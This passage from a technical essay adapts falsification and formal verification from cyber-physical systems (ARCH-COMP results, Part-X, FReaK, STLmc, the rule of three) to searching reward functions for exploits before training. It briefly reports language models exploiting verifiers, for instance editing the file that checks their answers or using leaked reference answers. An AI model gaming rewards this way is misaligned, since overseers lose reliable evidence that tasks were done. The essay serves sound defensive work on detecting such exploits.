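5. Keep testing the labelled regions occasionally, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
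6. Stop when the budget runs out, or when every region has a label or is too small to cut. Add up the parts of the space where the models predict a violation.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 with a system that pulls the jet up before it hits the ground. They varied the starting altitude, and the search chose the initial roll, pitch and yaw. At 2,300 feet, Part-X and random sampling both estimated that about 0.07% of starting orientations led to a crash. At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random samples produced no crash, but 4 of 50 Part-X runs, with up to 5,000 simulations each, found one. At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no crashes but still estimated that about 3 starting orientations in a million led to one, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 9 in a million. At 2,400 feet, where the system is known to be safe, the estimate was zero.

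These are sensible answers, but Part-X did much worse in the competition. On CC4, it found no violation and gave a 95% interval from zero to zero, while FReaK found violations in every run. The interval was also zero to zero for the competition's F-16 requirement, which four other search methods reportedly broke in all ten runs. The competition's checking software doesn't support this model, so nobody has independently confirmed those violations. Part-X also gave an interval of zero to zero for a requirement about the distances between the five cars, even though it had broken that requirement in nine of its ten runs.

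The interval can be this wrong because it describes only how much the estimate varies between runs and doesn't allow for all the models being wrong in the same way. Pedrielli and colleagues calculated it from 50 repeated runs for the F-16 experiments, and the competition's intervals presumably come from its ten runs. If the models in every run predict no violations, every estimate is zero and the interval has zero width.

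The theory behind Part-X also assumes that the robustness is smooth within each of several regions, that the settings of the Gaussian process are known in advance, and that the model fitted to the first few points passes a test of how well it predicts points left out of the fit. If the first few points all lie outside a narrow pocket of violations, the model can pass that test and still miss the pocket. Khandait and colleagues published the intervals in 2025 but declined to analyse them in depth.

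The journal version, *Part-X* (2023), suggests that engineers keep adding tests until the estimated probability of an undiscovered violation is low enough. This is risky for many rewards. A pass/fail verifier gives every failed attempt the same score, so a model fitted to a few hundred failures will predict failure everywhere with high confidence. Part-X can still be a good falsifier. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after about 35 simulations on average.

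### The rule of three

Random sampling is usually a worse way to find violations, but an empty result is easier to interpret. Suppose a share *p* of all inputs violates the requirement. The chance that *n* independent random trials all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest share that could plausibly go unnoticed, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

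p ≈ 3/n.

If a random search of n trials finds no violation, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the requirement at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,500 trials, the limit is 0.2%. If more than 0.2% of inputs violated the requirement, a search of this size would find a violation at least 95% of the time. The rule doesn't assume smoothness, and it holds however many numbers describe each input.

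Random sampling found no violation of AT1 in ten runs totaling 15,000 trials, so the share of inputs that violate it is probably below 0.02%. For the jet at 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 trials without a crash give an upper limit of 12 in a million on the crash rate, and Part-X estimated about 3 in a million. The rule of three gives reasonable limits in both cases, but a violation existed in each.

The rule doesn't apply to guided searches, whose trials aren't independent. ARIsTEO's ten empty runs on the engine-speed requirement in 2026 also add up to about 15,000 simulations, which would suggest a share below 0.02%. But random sampling needed only about 250 trials to find a violation, so the share must have been around 0.4%, some 20 times higher. (The two searches may have encoded their inputs differently, which could explain part of this.)

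For language models told to cheat, a trial is one attempt, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. There are often very few attempts. After the hacker–fixer loop's repairs, for example, Claude Opus 5 failed on 201 tasks, but it had only three attempts at each. The approximation 3/n is useless for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a limit of 63%, so three failures on a task are compatible with an exploit that works more than half the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts per task.

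### Why a small share is little comfort

When only a tiny share of input combinations makes a car or an aircraft violate a safety requirement, accidents will be rare if those combinations come up about as rarely in use as in random sampling. For a reward function, the share only indicates how hard an exploit is to find for the first time, because training can make the exploit common once a policy has earned reward from it.

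Suppose a game pays a huge reward for one exact sequence of 15 actions at the start of an episode, with three choices for each action. A random trial has a 1 in 3¹⁵, or 1 in 14,348,907, chance of finding the exploit, so a search of 1,500 random trials has a 99.99% chance of missing it. The designer could correctly conclude that less than 0.2% of action sequences are exploits, but this limit is about 29,000 times the true share. If training then includes 100 million exploratory episodes that start with random actions, it will hit the exploit about seven times.

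The table shows the chance of hitting the exploit at least once for sequences of different lengths.

| Length of the sequence | 1,500 random episodes | 100 million random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actions | 99.8% | Practically 100% |
| 7 actions | 50% | Practically 100% |
| 10 actions | 2.5% | Practically 100% |
| 15 actions | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 17 actions | 0.001% | 54% |
| 20 actions | 0.00004% | 2.8% |

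Training makes about 67,000 times as many attempts as the search here, but this lets it find exploits only about ten actions longer. The most worrying exploits need between about 8 and 17 exact actions, because the search will probably miss them and training may well find them.

In real training, a policy may be less or more likely to learn an exploit than this example suggests. A policy soon stops acting at random, and if it comes to prefer other actions, it may never try the right sequence. Seven successes may also be too few for the policy to learn from. But many exploits can start at any point in an episode or work with many different sequences, which makes them easier for both the search and the policy to find.

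The example also assumes that the reward comes only at the end. If the score rose a little with each correct action, a guided search that changed one action at a time would need at most 45 trials, three for each action. A guided search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence against exploits that raise the score gradually than against exploits that raise it only at the end.

The same arithmetic gives a general limit on random searches. Suppose the search runs *n* random episodes and training will run *N*. An empty search can't rule out an exploit with a share of 3/n, and random exploration during training would hit such an exploit

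3N/n times.

If the search uses 1% as many episodes as training and finds nothing, training could still run into an exploit as many as 300 times. To bring that number down to one, the search would need three times as many episodes as training. A random search much smaller than training therefore can't rule out everything that training would stumble on. A search that small has to be guided by the score, the reward code or knowledge of the task.

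### Testing the search with planted exploits

The designer can measure how good a guided search is by planting known exploits in copies of the environment, running the search on each copy, and counting how many it finds. The rule of three can't be used to measure this.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tests its tool on five artificial systems from a procedure for measuring the strength of falsifiers. ARCH-COMP adopted five such systems in 2025. No tool has broken the requirement for one of them, SB2, in either year since. Neither competition report says whether a violation exists, so it's unclear whether the tools failed or there was nothing to find. Planting an exploit removes this doubt, because the designer can replay it to confirm that it exists.

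No one appears to have published such a test of a falsifier for reward functions, but the materials for one exist. EleutherAI's coding problems already contain planted exploits, which researchers have so far used mainly to study what models learn. Designers could also plant realistic exploits by undoing past fixes that closed them, such as some of those Zarov and colleagues made to their training environments. Designers who invent exploits instead will tend to choose the kinds they already know how to look for.

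The rule of three applies to planted exploits as well. If a search finds all 20 planted exploits, it probably misses no more than about 14% of exploits like them. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 planted exploits with no misses.

An empty search is stronger evidence that an environment has no exploit when this detection rate is higher. Suppose 200 of 1,000 environments contain an exploit, close to the share that audits of command-line tasks have found.

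| Share of exploits the search detects | Environments with an empty result | How many of these contain an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 | 20 (2.4%) |
| 50% | 900 | 100 (11%) |
| 10% | 980 | 180 (18%) |

Before the search, each environment had a 20% chance of containing an exploit. If the search finds nothing, that chance barely changes when the search detects 10% of exploits, but falls to 2.4% when it detects 90%. Without a measured detection rate, the designer can't tell which of these cases applies.

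The planted exploits should also vary in difficulty. If they require sequences of 3, 5, 8 and 12 exact actions, for example, the designer can see roughly where the search stops succeeding. The designer should also account for failed runs. ARCH-COMP's averages include only successful runs, so a tool that broke CC4 once in ten attempts in 2025 is listed with an average of 561 simulations. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) instead uses survival analysis to compare falsifiers, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A run that ends without a violation then counts as "not found after 1,500 simulations" instead of being left out of the average.

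An attacker's past successes in the same environments are weaker evidence. The hack agent that MiMo-V2.6's developers used had found exploits in their environments, but they had fixed all of them, so any that remained were ones it tended to miss.

### Searching in different ways and measuring coverage

Several searches that find nothing are better evidence than one only if they tend to miss different violations. Random sampling, ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS all found nothing on AT1 and CC4, although both have violations. If the three searches were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance of all three missing it would be 12.5%. The real chance can be higher because the same feature of a problem, such as a very small violating region or a flat score, can defeat several optimizers at once.

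The tools that did break AT1 used different approaches. FReaK builds a simplified model of the car and solves for the worst input. GLLMPro could draw on GPT-5's knowledge of cars. FalCAuN, a tool by Waga, tried only three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings, and it broke AT1 in every run. These coarse settings happen to suit AT1, which only nearly full throttle can violate. For a reward function, it might be sensible to combine random sampling, a guided search, a language model that reads the code, and a quick test of extreme behaviours such as doing nothing or repeating one action forever.

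Coverage measures show how much of the environment a search has examined. In *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues combine how much of the input space the search explored with how thoroughly it examined the areas where robustness was low. *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification* (2021) fits a model to the scores from a finished search to estimate the probability that the unexplored parts contain no violation. Like Part-X, this relies on nearby inputs having similar scores. Part-X can also divide up the space using the trajectories from any other search, without running new simulations, which would show a designer where that search had tested very little.

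*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) distinguishes diverse inputs from diverse behaviour. A thousand different steering sequences are diverse inputs, but if they all steer the boat into the same wall, the search has tested very little behaviour. For rewards, diversity of behaviour is probably the better measure. The designer could record which states the search reached and which lines of the reward code it ran. If the search never ran a line that gives reward, finding nothing is almost no evidence about exploits that use that line.

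A search can run every line of the reward code and still miss an exploit. When the robot on the line walks to the goal as intended, it gets both the reward for forward steps and the bonus for arriving, so a single trajectory covers all of the code. The exploit of stepping forward and back uses the same code in a different order. Finding no exploit despite high coverage is therefore only weak evidence that a reward is safe, though low coverage is still a good reason to keep searching.

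The designer can often keep searching. ARCH-COMP sets a limit of 1,500 simulations to make the tools comparable, but many training environments run fast enough for millions of episodes. A reasonable approach is to start with a budget that is a share of the planned training run, then increase it until the search stops recovering additional planted exploits.

When a search finds no violation, the designer should keep more than that result. Waga writes that a failed search usually yields very little information. As it searches, FalCAuN builds a simplified model of how the system responds to inputs, which may help explain why the search failed. A falsifier for rewards can save the trajectories that came closest to a violation and the highest-scoring ones that it classified as honest. If the task formula was too lenient, some of those classified as honest may be exploits, which a person watching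 them might notice.

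## Sound analysis of a reward compared with search

When a search finds no exploit, the designer knows the highest return among the trajectories tried, but not how much more an untried one could earn. A sound analysis can find a return that no trajectory can exceed by working through the code of the reward and the environment, without running individual episodes.

Finding the exact maximum reward is undecidable in general, so no method can do it for every environment. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) draws the same conclusion about the lowest robustness among a system's behaviours. A sound analysis avoids this problem by computing a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible value but may also contain values that cannot occur. The set of all numbers would always be correct, so the difficulty is making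 the set small enough to be useful.

### A lower and an upper bound

The robot on the line has up to 100 steps, and earns 1 for each forward step and 10 for reaching position 10. Suppose the best behavior a short search finds is stepping forward and back for the whole episode, which earns 50. This shows that the highest possible return is at least 50.

The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval analysis, which replaces each number in a program with a range. On each step, the forward reward is between 0 and 1 and the bonus is between 0 and 10, so the step's reward is between 0 and 11. Over 100 steps, the return is at most 1,100.

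This bound allows the robot to collect the bonus 100 times. If the analysis also keeps a range for the position, the robot is between −*t* and *t* after *t* steps, so it can't get the bonus before the tenth step, and the bound falls slightly, to 100 + 91 × 10 = 1,010. The bound falls much further, to 100 + 10 = 110, if the analysis takes into account that arrival ends the episode, because the robot can then get the bonus only once.

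The true maximum, 65, lies between 50 and 110. The upper bound is still too high because it includes an impossible trajectory: a robot that stepped forward 100 times would have arrived after ten steps. Interval analysis keeps separate ranges for the position and the reward, and so loses the connection between them. Let F be the number of forward steps and B the number of backward steps. If the robot arrives, then

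F − B = 10 and F + B ≤ 100.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2F ≤ 110, so F is at most 55 and the return is at most 65. If the robot never arrives, F − B is at most 9, so the return is at most 54. An analysis that tracks both counts together therefore proves that the return cannot exceed 65.

The two bounds are useful even if they don't meet, because the designer mainly needs to know where they lie relative to the threshold *c*, which was 20.5 for this robot. If the lower bound is above *c*, some trajectory earns more than an honest solution should. If the upper bound is below *c*, no trajectory reaches the threshold. "R ≥ c implies T" then holds for any task formula T, so the designer doesn't have to write one. If *c* lies between the bounds, the designer has to search for longer or analyse the reward more precisely.

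### Repairing the robot's reward

The lower bound of 50 shows that the original reward needs repair. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for each backward step, stepping forward and back earns nothing, and a new search finds no trajectory that earns more than 20.

The reward for a move is now between −1 and 1, but its highest value is still 1, so the interval bound is still 100 + 10 = 110. This is a false alarm, because no trajectory can now earn more than 20.

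Proving this takes an analysis that tracks the sum of the steps. The return and the position both start at 0. A forward step adds 1 to both, a backward step subtracts 1 from both, and standing still changes neither. So the return equals the position until the robot gets the bonus. The position never exceeds 10, so the return, including the bonus, never exceeds 10 + 10 = 20.

| Method | Original reward | With a charge for backward steps |
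|---|---|---|
| Search | At least 50 | At least 20 |
| Intervals, bonus on any step | At most 1,100 | At most 1,100 |
| Intervals, bonus only once | At most 110 | At most 110 |
| Forward and backward steps tracked together | At most 65 | At most 20 |
| True maximum | 65 | 20 |

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the return equals the position". The proof works for episodes of any length, whereas the interval bound would rise to 1,010 for episodes of 1,000 steps. But a person or a program has to find the invariant.

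The same contrast appears in tools that engineers use. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a test with a chemical reaction between three substances, whose concentrations change according to

x′ = −αx + βyz

y′ = αx − βyz − γy²

z′ = γy².

The right-hand sides of the equations add up to zero, so the total concentration never changes. Four tools that compute sets of reachable states had to show that the total stays within a range narrower than 0.00001 after 40 seconds. Their run times ranged from 25 to 6,432 seconds, depending on the tool and the reaction rates, and none could show that the total is exactly constant. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that works with the equations symbolically, proved in 0.2 seconds that the total is constant for all reaction rates.

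KeYmaera X did much worse on a pair of coupled oscillators, which have no such convenient sum. It needed 54 million proof steps to prove a simplified version of the requirement for only the first 0.1 of 7 seconds. JuliaReach, one of the set-based tools, covered all 7 seconds in 0.4 seconds of computing time. So a designer can't expect one kind of analysis to suit every reward.

### Exploits that earn no more than honest work

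The repaired reward still has a weakness that the bound of 20 doesn't show. A robot that steps forward and back for 90 steps and then walks to the goal now earns 20, the same as one that walks straight there. If the task is to arrive within 20 steps, the wandering robot fails but still gets full reward. Unless training discounts later rewards, the reward doesn't favour the direct route.

With *c* at 20.5, the slow robot isn't a counterexample because its return is too low. Lowering *c* to 19.5 would make the robot a counterexample, but the upper bound of 20 would then be above the threshold. The designer could no longer use the bound alone to determine whether a counterexample exists, and would have to analyse the return and the task formula together.

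A further repair, subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step, makes this possible. A robot that arrives after *n* steps then earns 20 − 0.1*n*, so the direct walk earns 19 and the slow one 10. A robot that never arrives earns less than 10, so any return of at least 18 guarantees arrival within 20 steps. This proves the implication itself, which a bound on the return alone could not do.

Pass/fail verifiers have the same problem in an extreme form. The highest reward is 1 and a correct program earns it, so the lower and upper bounds are both 1 before anyone analyses the code. Exploits also earn 1, so to rule them out the designer would have to prove that every accepted output does the task.

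A proof may be feasible when the verifier is a few lines of arithmetic, as in the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used. But their models could edit the file that tests the answer, so a proof about the original file would not have ruled out that exploit. A proof for a general coding task would have to cover every program the model might submit and everything those programs might do to the verifier.

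### What each method needs

A falsifier can make do with a simulator, but a sound analysis needs source code or equations for everything that can affect the reward.

| | Search | Sound analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | A simulator that runs | Source code or equations |
| **Result** | A trajectory that anyone can replay | A bound, which may come from an impossible trajectory |
| **Cost** | Rises with the number of simulations, and the designer can stop at any time | Ranges from under a second to hours, and may yield no useful bound |
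| **Scale** | Runs on large simulators, but easily misses long, exact sequences | Works best on small systems or ones with a simple structure |
| **Neural networks** | Runs them like any other code | Handles only fairly small ones when they interact with a changing environment |
| **Physical parts** | Can test the real equipment, if this is safe | Needs a mathematical model of them |

Tools for analysing source code may not support the language the reward is written in. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on a yearly competition for such tools, which covers C, Java and SV-LIB, a format for verification tasks. Most reinforcement learning environments are Python programs. A designer could translate the reward by hand, but the proof would then apply only to the translation, and a mistake in the translation could hide an exploit.

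The analysis also has to cover more than the reward function. A proof that the reward function grades answers correctly would not have revealed the leaked reference answers that Zarov and colleagues found, because a copied reference answer is still correct. A search that runs the whole environment could find such a leak.

### How far reachability tools have come

ARCH-COMP tests reachability tools as well as falsifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for systems controlled by a neural network. The report covers four tools and 12 test systems, whose networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The set of proved, disproved and unresolved cases was essentially the same as in 2025.

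One unresolved case is a spacecraft-docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that drops as it approaches its target. Simulations suggest that it does, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach, the two tools with results for this case, could prove it for the full range of starting states. CORA's set of reachable states grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. If a falsifier found no violation here, the designer would be no worse off than with these tools.

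Sound analysis often has difficulty with wide starting ranges. On a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, the tool DynIbex took 12 seconds when each starting value could vary by 0.01 in either direction, and 1,820 seconds when it could vary by 0.1. The final range for one variable also grew from 0.01 to 2.07. Splitting the starting states into smaller sets helps but adds computation. To prove that a controller holds a small drone at the right height, CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 sets and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds.

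Linear systems are much easier. Althoff (2026) describes a test with a vibrating beam that has between 200 and 2,000 variables, while the drone has 12. The reward models and judges used to train language models have far more parts than any of the neural networks in the competition, and they are not linear. A useful bound on their scores seems out of reach for now. (Many have a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, which gives an upper bound straight away but doesn't rule out exploits.)

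The result can also depend on small choices in the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range when the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, treated the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. The designer should therefore analyse a reward using the time step that training will use.

Reachability tools also use some search. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the requirement. If one does, CORA checks that run with reachability analysis, because rounding errors in the simulation could have produced a false violation.

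### Proving a requirement up to a margin

Most reachability tools check that a system stays out of bad states or reaches good ones. Requirements with nested conditions need a more general tool. *STLmc* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2022) introduced a model checker of the same name for signal temporal logic. It tries to prove that a formula's robustness stays above a chosen margin ε for every trajectory within two limits. One is the trajectory's length, and the other, N, is the number of times the system may switch modes or any part of the formula may change between true and false.

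The method has three steps:

1. Make the requirement harder by ε. For example, "x is below 0" becomes "x is below −ε".
2. Write a set of constraints that has a solution exactly when some trajectory within the limits violates the harder requirement.
3. Give the constraints to an SMT solver. If they have no solution, every trajectory within the limits satisfies the original requirement by a margin of at least ε.

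Yu and colleagues demonstrate this on two connected rooms with a heater in each. Both rooms start between 18 and 22 degrees. The second room must cool to 19 degrees or less at some moment in the first 15 seconds, and the first room must stay at 14 or above until then. STLmc took 819 seconds to prove this requirement with a margin of 0.5, for trajectories of up to 25 seconds with at most five changes. The proof covers every starting temperature in the range, whereas a falsifier could only have tried them one at a time.

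If the solver finds a solution, the trajectory may still satisfy the original requirement by a margin of less than ε. For a reward, that trajectory could be worth reading because it may show an exploit that falls just short of the threshold.

STLmc would be hard to apply to most training environments. Its user has to describe the system as a hybrid automaton, writing out each mode, its equations and the conditions for switching. In the published tests, N was at most 20, and only 5 for systems with the most general equations. The robot on the line makes 100 moves, and if each counted as a change, N would have to be at least 100.

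### Reachable sets on a learned model

FReaK, the falsifier that broke several ARCH-COMP requirements other tools missed, gets around the need for equations by learning a simple model from simulations. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, use a technique called Koopman linearization, which adds new variables to a system until its behaviour is roughly linear. Suppose that at each step

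x becomes 0.9x, and y becomes 0.5y + x².

The square makes this nonlinear. If *z* stands for x², then *z* becomes 0.81*z* and *y* becomes 0.5*y* + *z*, so all three variables follow linear rules. Most systems can't be made exactly linear this way, but adding enough variables can often give a good approximation.

The search then works roughly like this:

1. Run some simulations and fit a linear model to them.
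2. Compute the set of states that the linear model can reach under all permitted inputs.
3. Find the trajectory in this set with the lowest robustness.
4. Run the same input on the real simulator. If it violates the requirement, it is a counterexample.
5. If it doesn't, add the new trajectory to the data and fit the model again.

Because the second and third steps cover all permitted inputs at once, FReaK can find a very small region of violations that sampling would probably miss. The fourth step prevents false alarms. But the linear model is only an approximation, so the real system may have violations even if the model has none.

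*Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) measured errors of up to a few percent on its test systems and left guaranteed error bounds to future work. Even a 1% error would matter for the simulated car, because full throttle exceeds its limit of 120 by only 0.2, and 1% of 120 is 1.2. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) offers guarantees for models of this kind, but they hold only with a certain probability.

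Other learned models have the same limitation. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes NN-Fal, which trains a neural network to imitate the system and then runs a neural network verifier on that network. Even a complete proof about the network might not hold for the system, because the network only approximates it.

FReaK's third step can also be slow because it solves an optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the bottleneck. The work can grow exponentially with the number of such variables. Thirty of them have about a billion combinations, although solvers usually avoid trying them all.

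For rewards, FReaK would probably work best when both the environment and the score change smoothly, as in many robotics tasks. A bonus that appears only at one exact position is hard to approximate with a linear model, and it isn't clear how the method would apply to an agent that writes text.

A sound analysis can also narrow a search. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, used a reachability algorithm to reduce an optimizer's search space, which made the search faster and let it find violations of more requirements. Under the robot's original reward, a trajectory that arrives earns exactly 20 + B, where B is the number of backward steps. One that never steps back can't earn more than 20, so the search can concentrate on those that step back.

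### Counterexamples or proofs

Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *REAFFIRM*, argue that engineers in practice prefer counterexamples, which help them fix designs that are too complex to verify formally. A bound of 110 on the robot's return would help a designer much less, because it doesn't come with a trajectory to watch and, after the first repair, doesn't point to any fault.

False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose a sound analysis raised an alarm for 900 of 1,000 environments, and 200 of those 900 had exploits. The designer could safely approve the 100 environments without alarms, but would still have to find the 200 faulty ones among the rest. A search that found exploits in 150 of the faulty environments would miss the other 50, but it would give the designer 150 recordings to act on immediately.

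A repair checked only by searching for counterexamples may not hold outside the cases simulated. Nguyen and colleagues built a tool that repairs a controller by adjusting a number until Breach finds no more violations or runs out of budget. In one case, an attacker sends false GPS readings to a car with adaptive cruise control, and the tool sets how large an error the car should tolerate before it ignores the GPS. The tool found a value in 88 seconds. But the simulated attacks used a constant error in each run, so the result doesn't show that the car would be safe against an attacker who varied the error.

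Like that attacker, training keeps changing behaviour in whatever direction earns more reward. Suppose the designer had penalized the robot only 0.9 for each backward step. A robot that arrives after B backward steps would earn 20 + 0.1B. If the falsifier tried no more than four backward steps, the highest return it found would be 20.4, just below the threshold of 20.5, and it would report no exploit. Training could add backward steps gradually, earning 0.1 more for each, until it reached 45 steps and a return of 24.5. An attempt to prove that no trajectory earns more than 20 would fail for this reward, which would alert the designer before training began.

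The case for proofs is therefore stronger for rewards than for most physical systems, where nothing looks for the remaining faults. But a proof holds up under training only if it covers everything the policy can influence. This is currently impractical for most language model environments, so their designers have to rely on search. For a hand-written reward that adds up a few simple terms, it makes sense to search first, fix any exploits found, and then try to prove an upper bound on the repaired reward.

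Designers can also write rewards that are easier to analyse. Sasaki and colleagues describe two controllers for the same robot navigation task, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of nearby states instead of single ones. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds the second.

The robot's reward allows a much simpler change. If the code stops rewarding forward steps after the first ten, they can add at most 10 in total, and the bonus can add at most another 10. Even plain interval analysis then gives an upper bound of 20, without an invariant. The slow robot would still get as much reward as the direct one, so the designer would also need the small penalty for each step.
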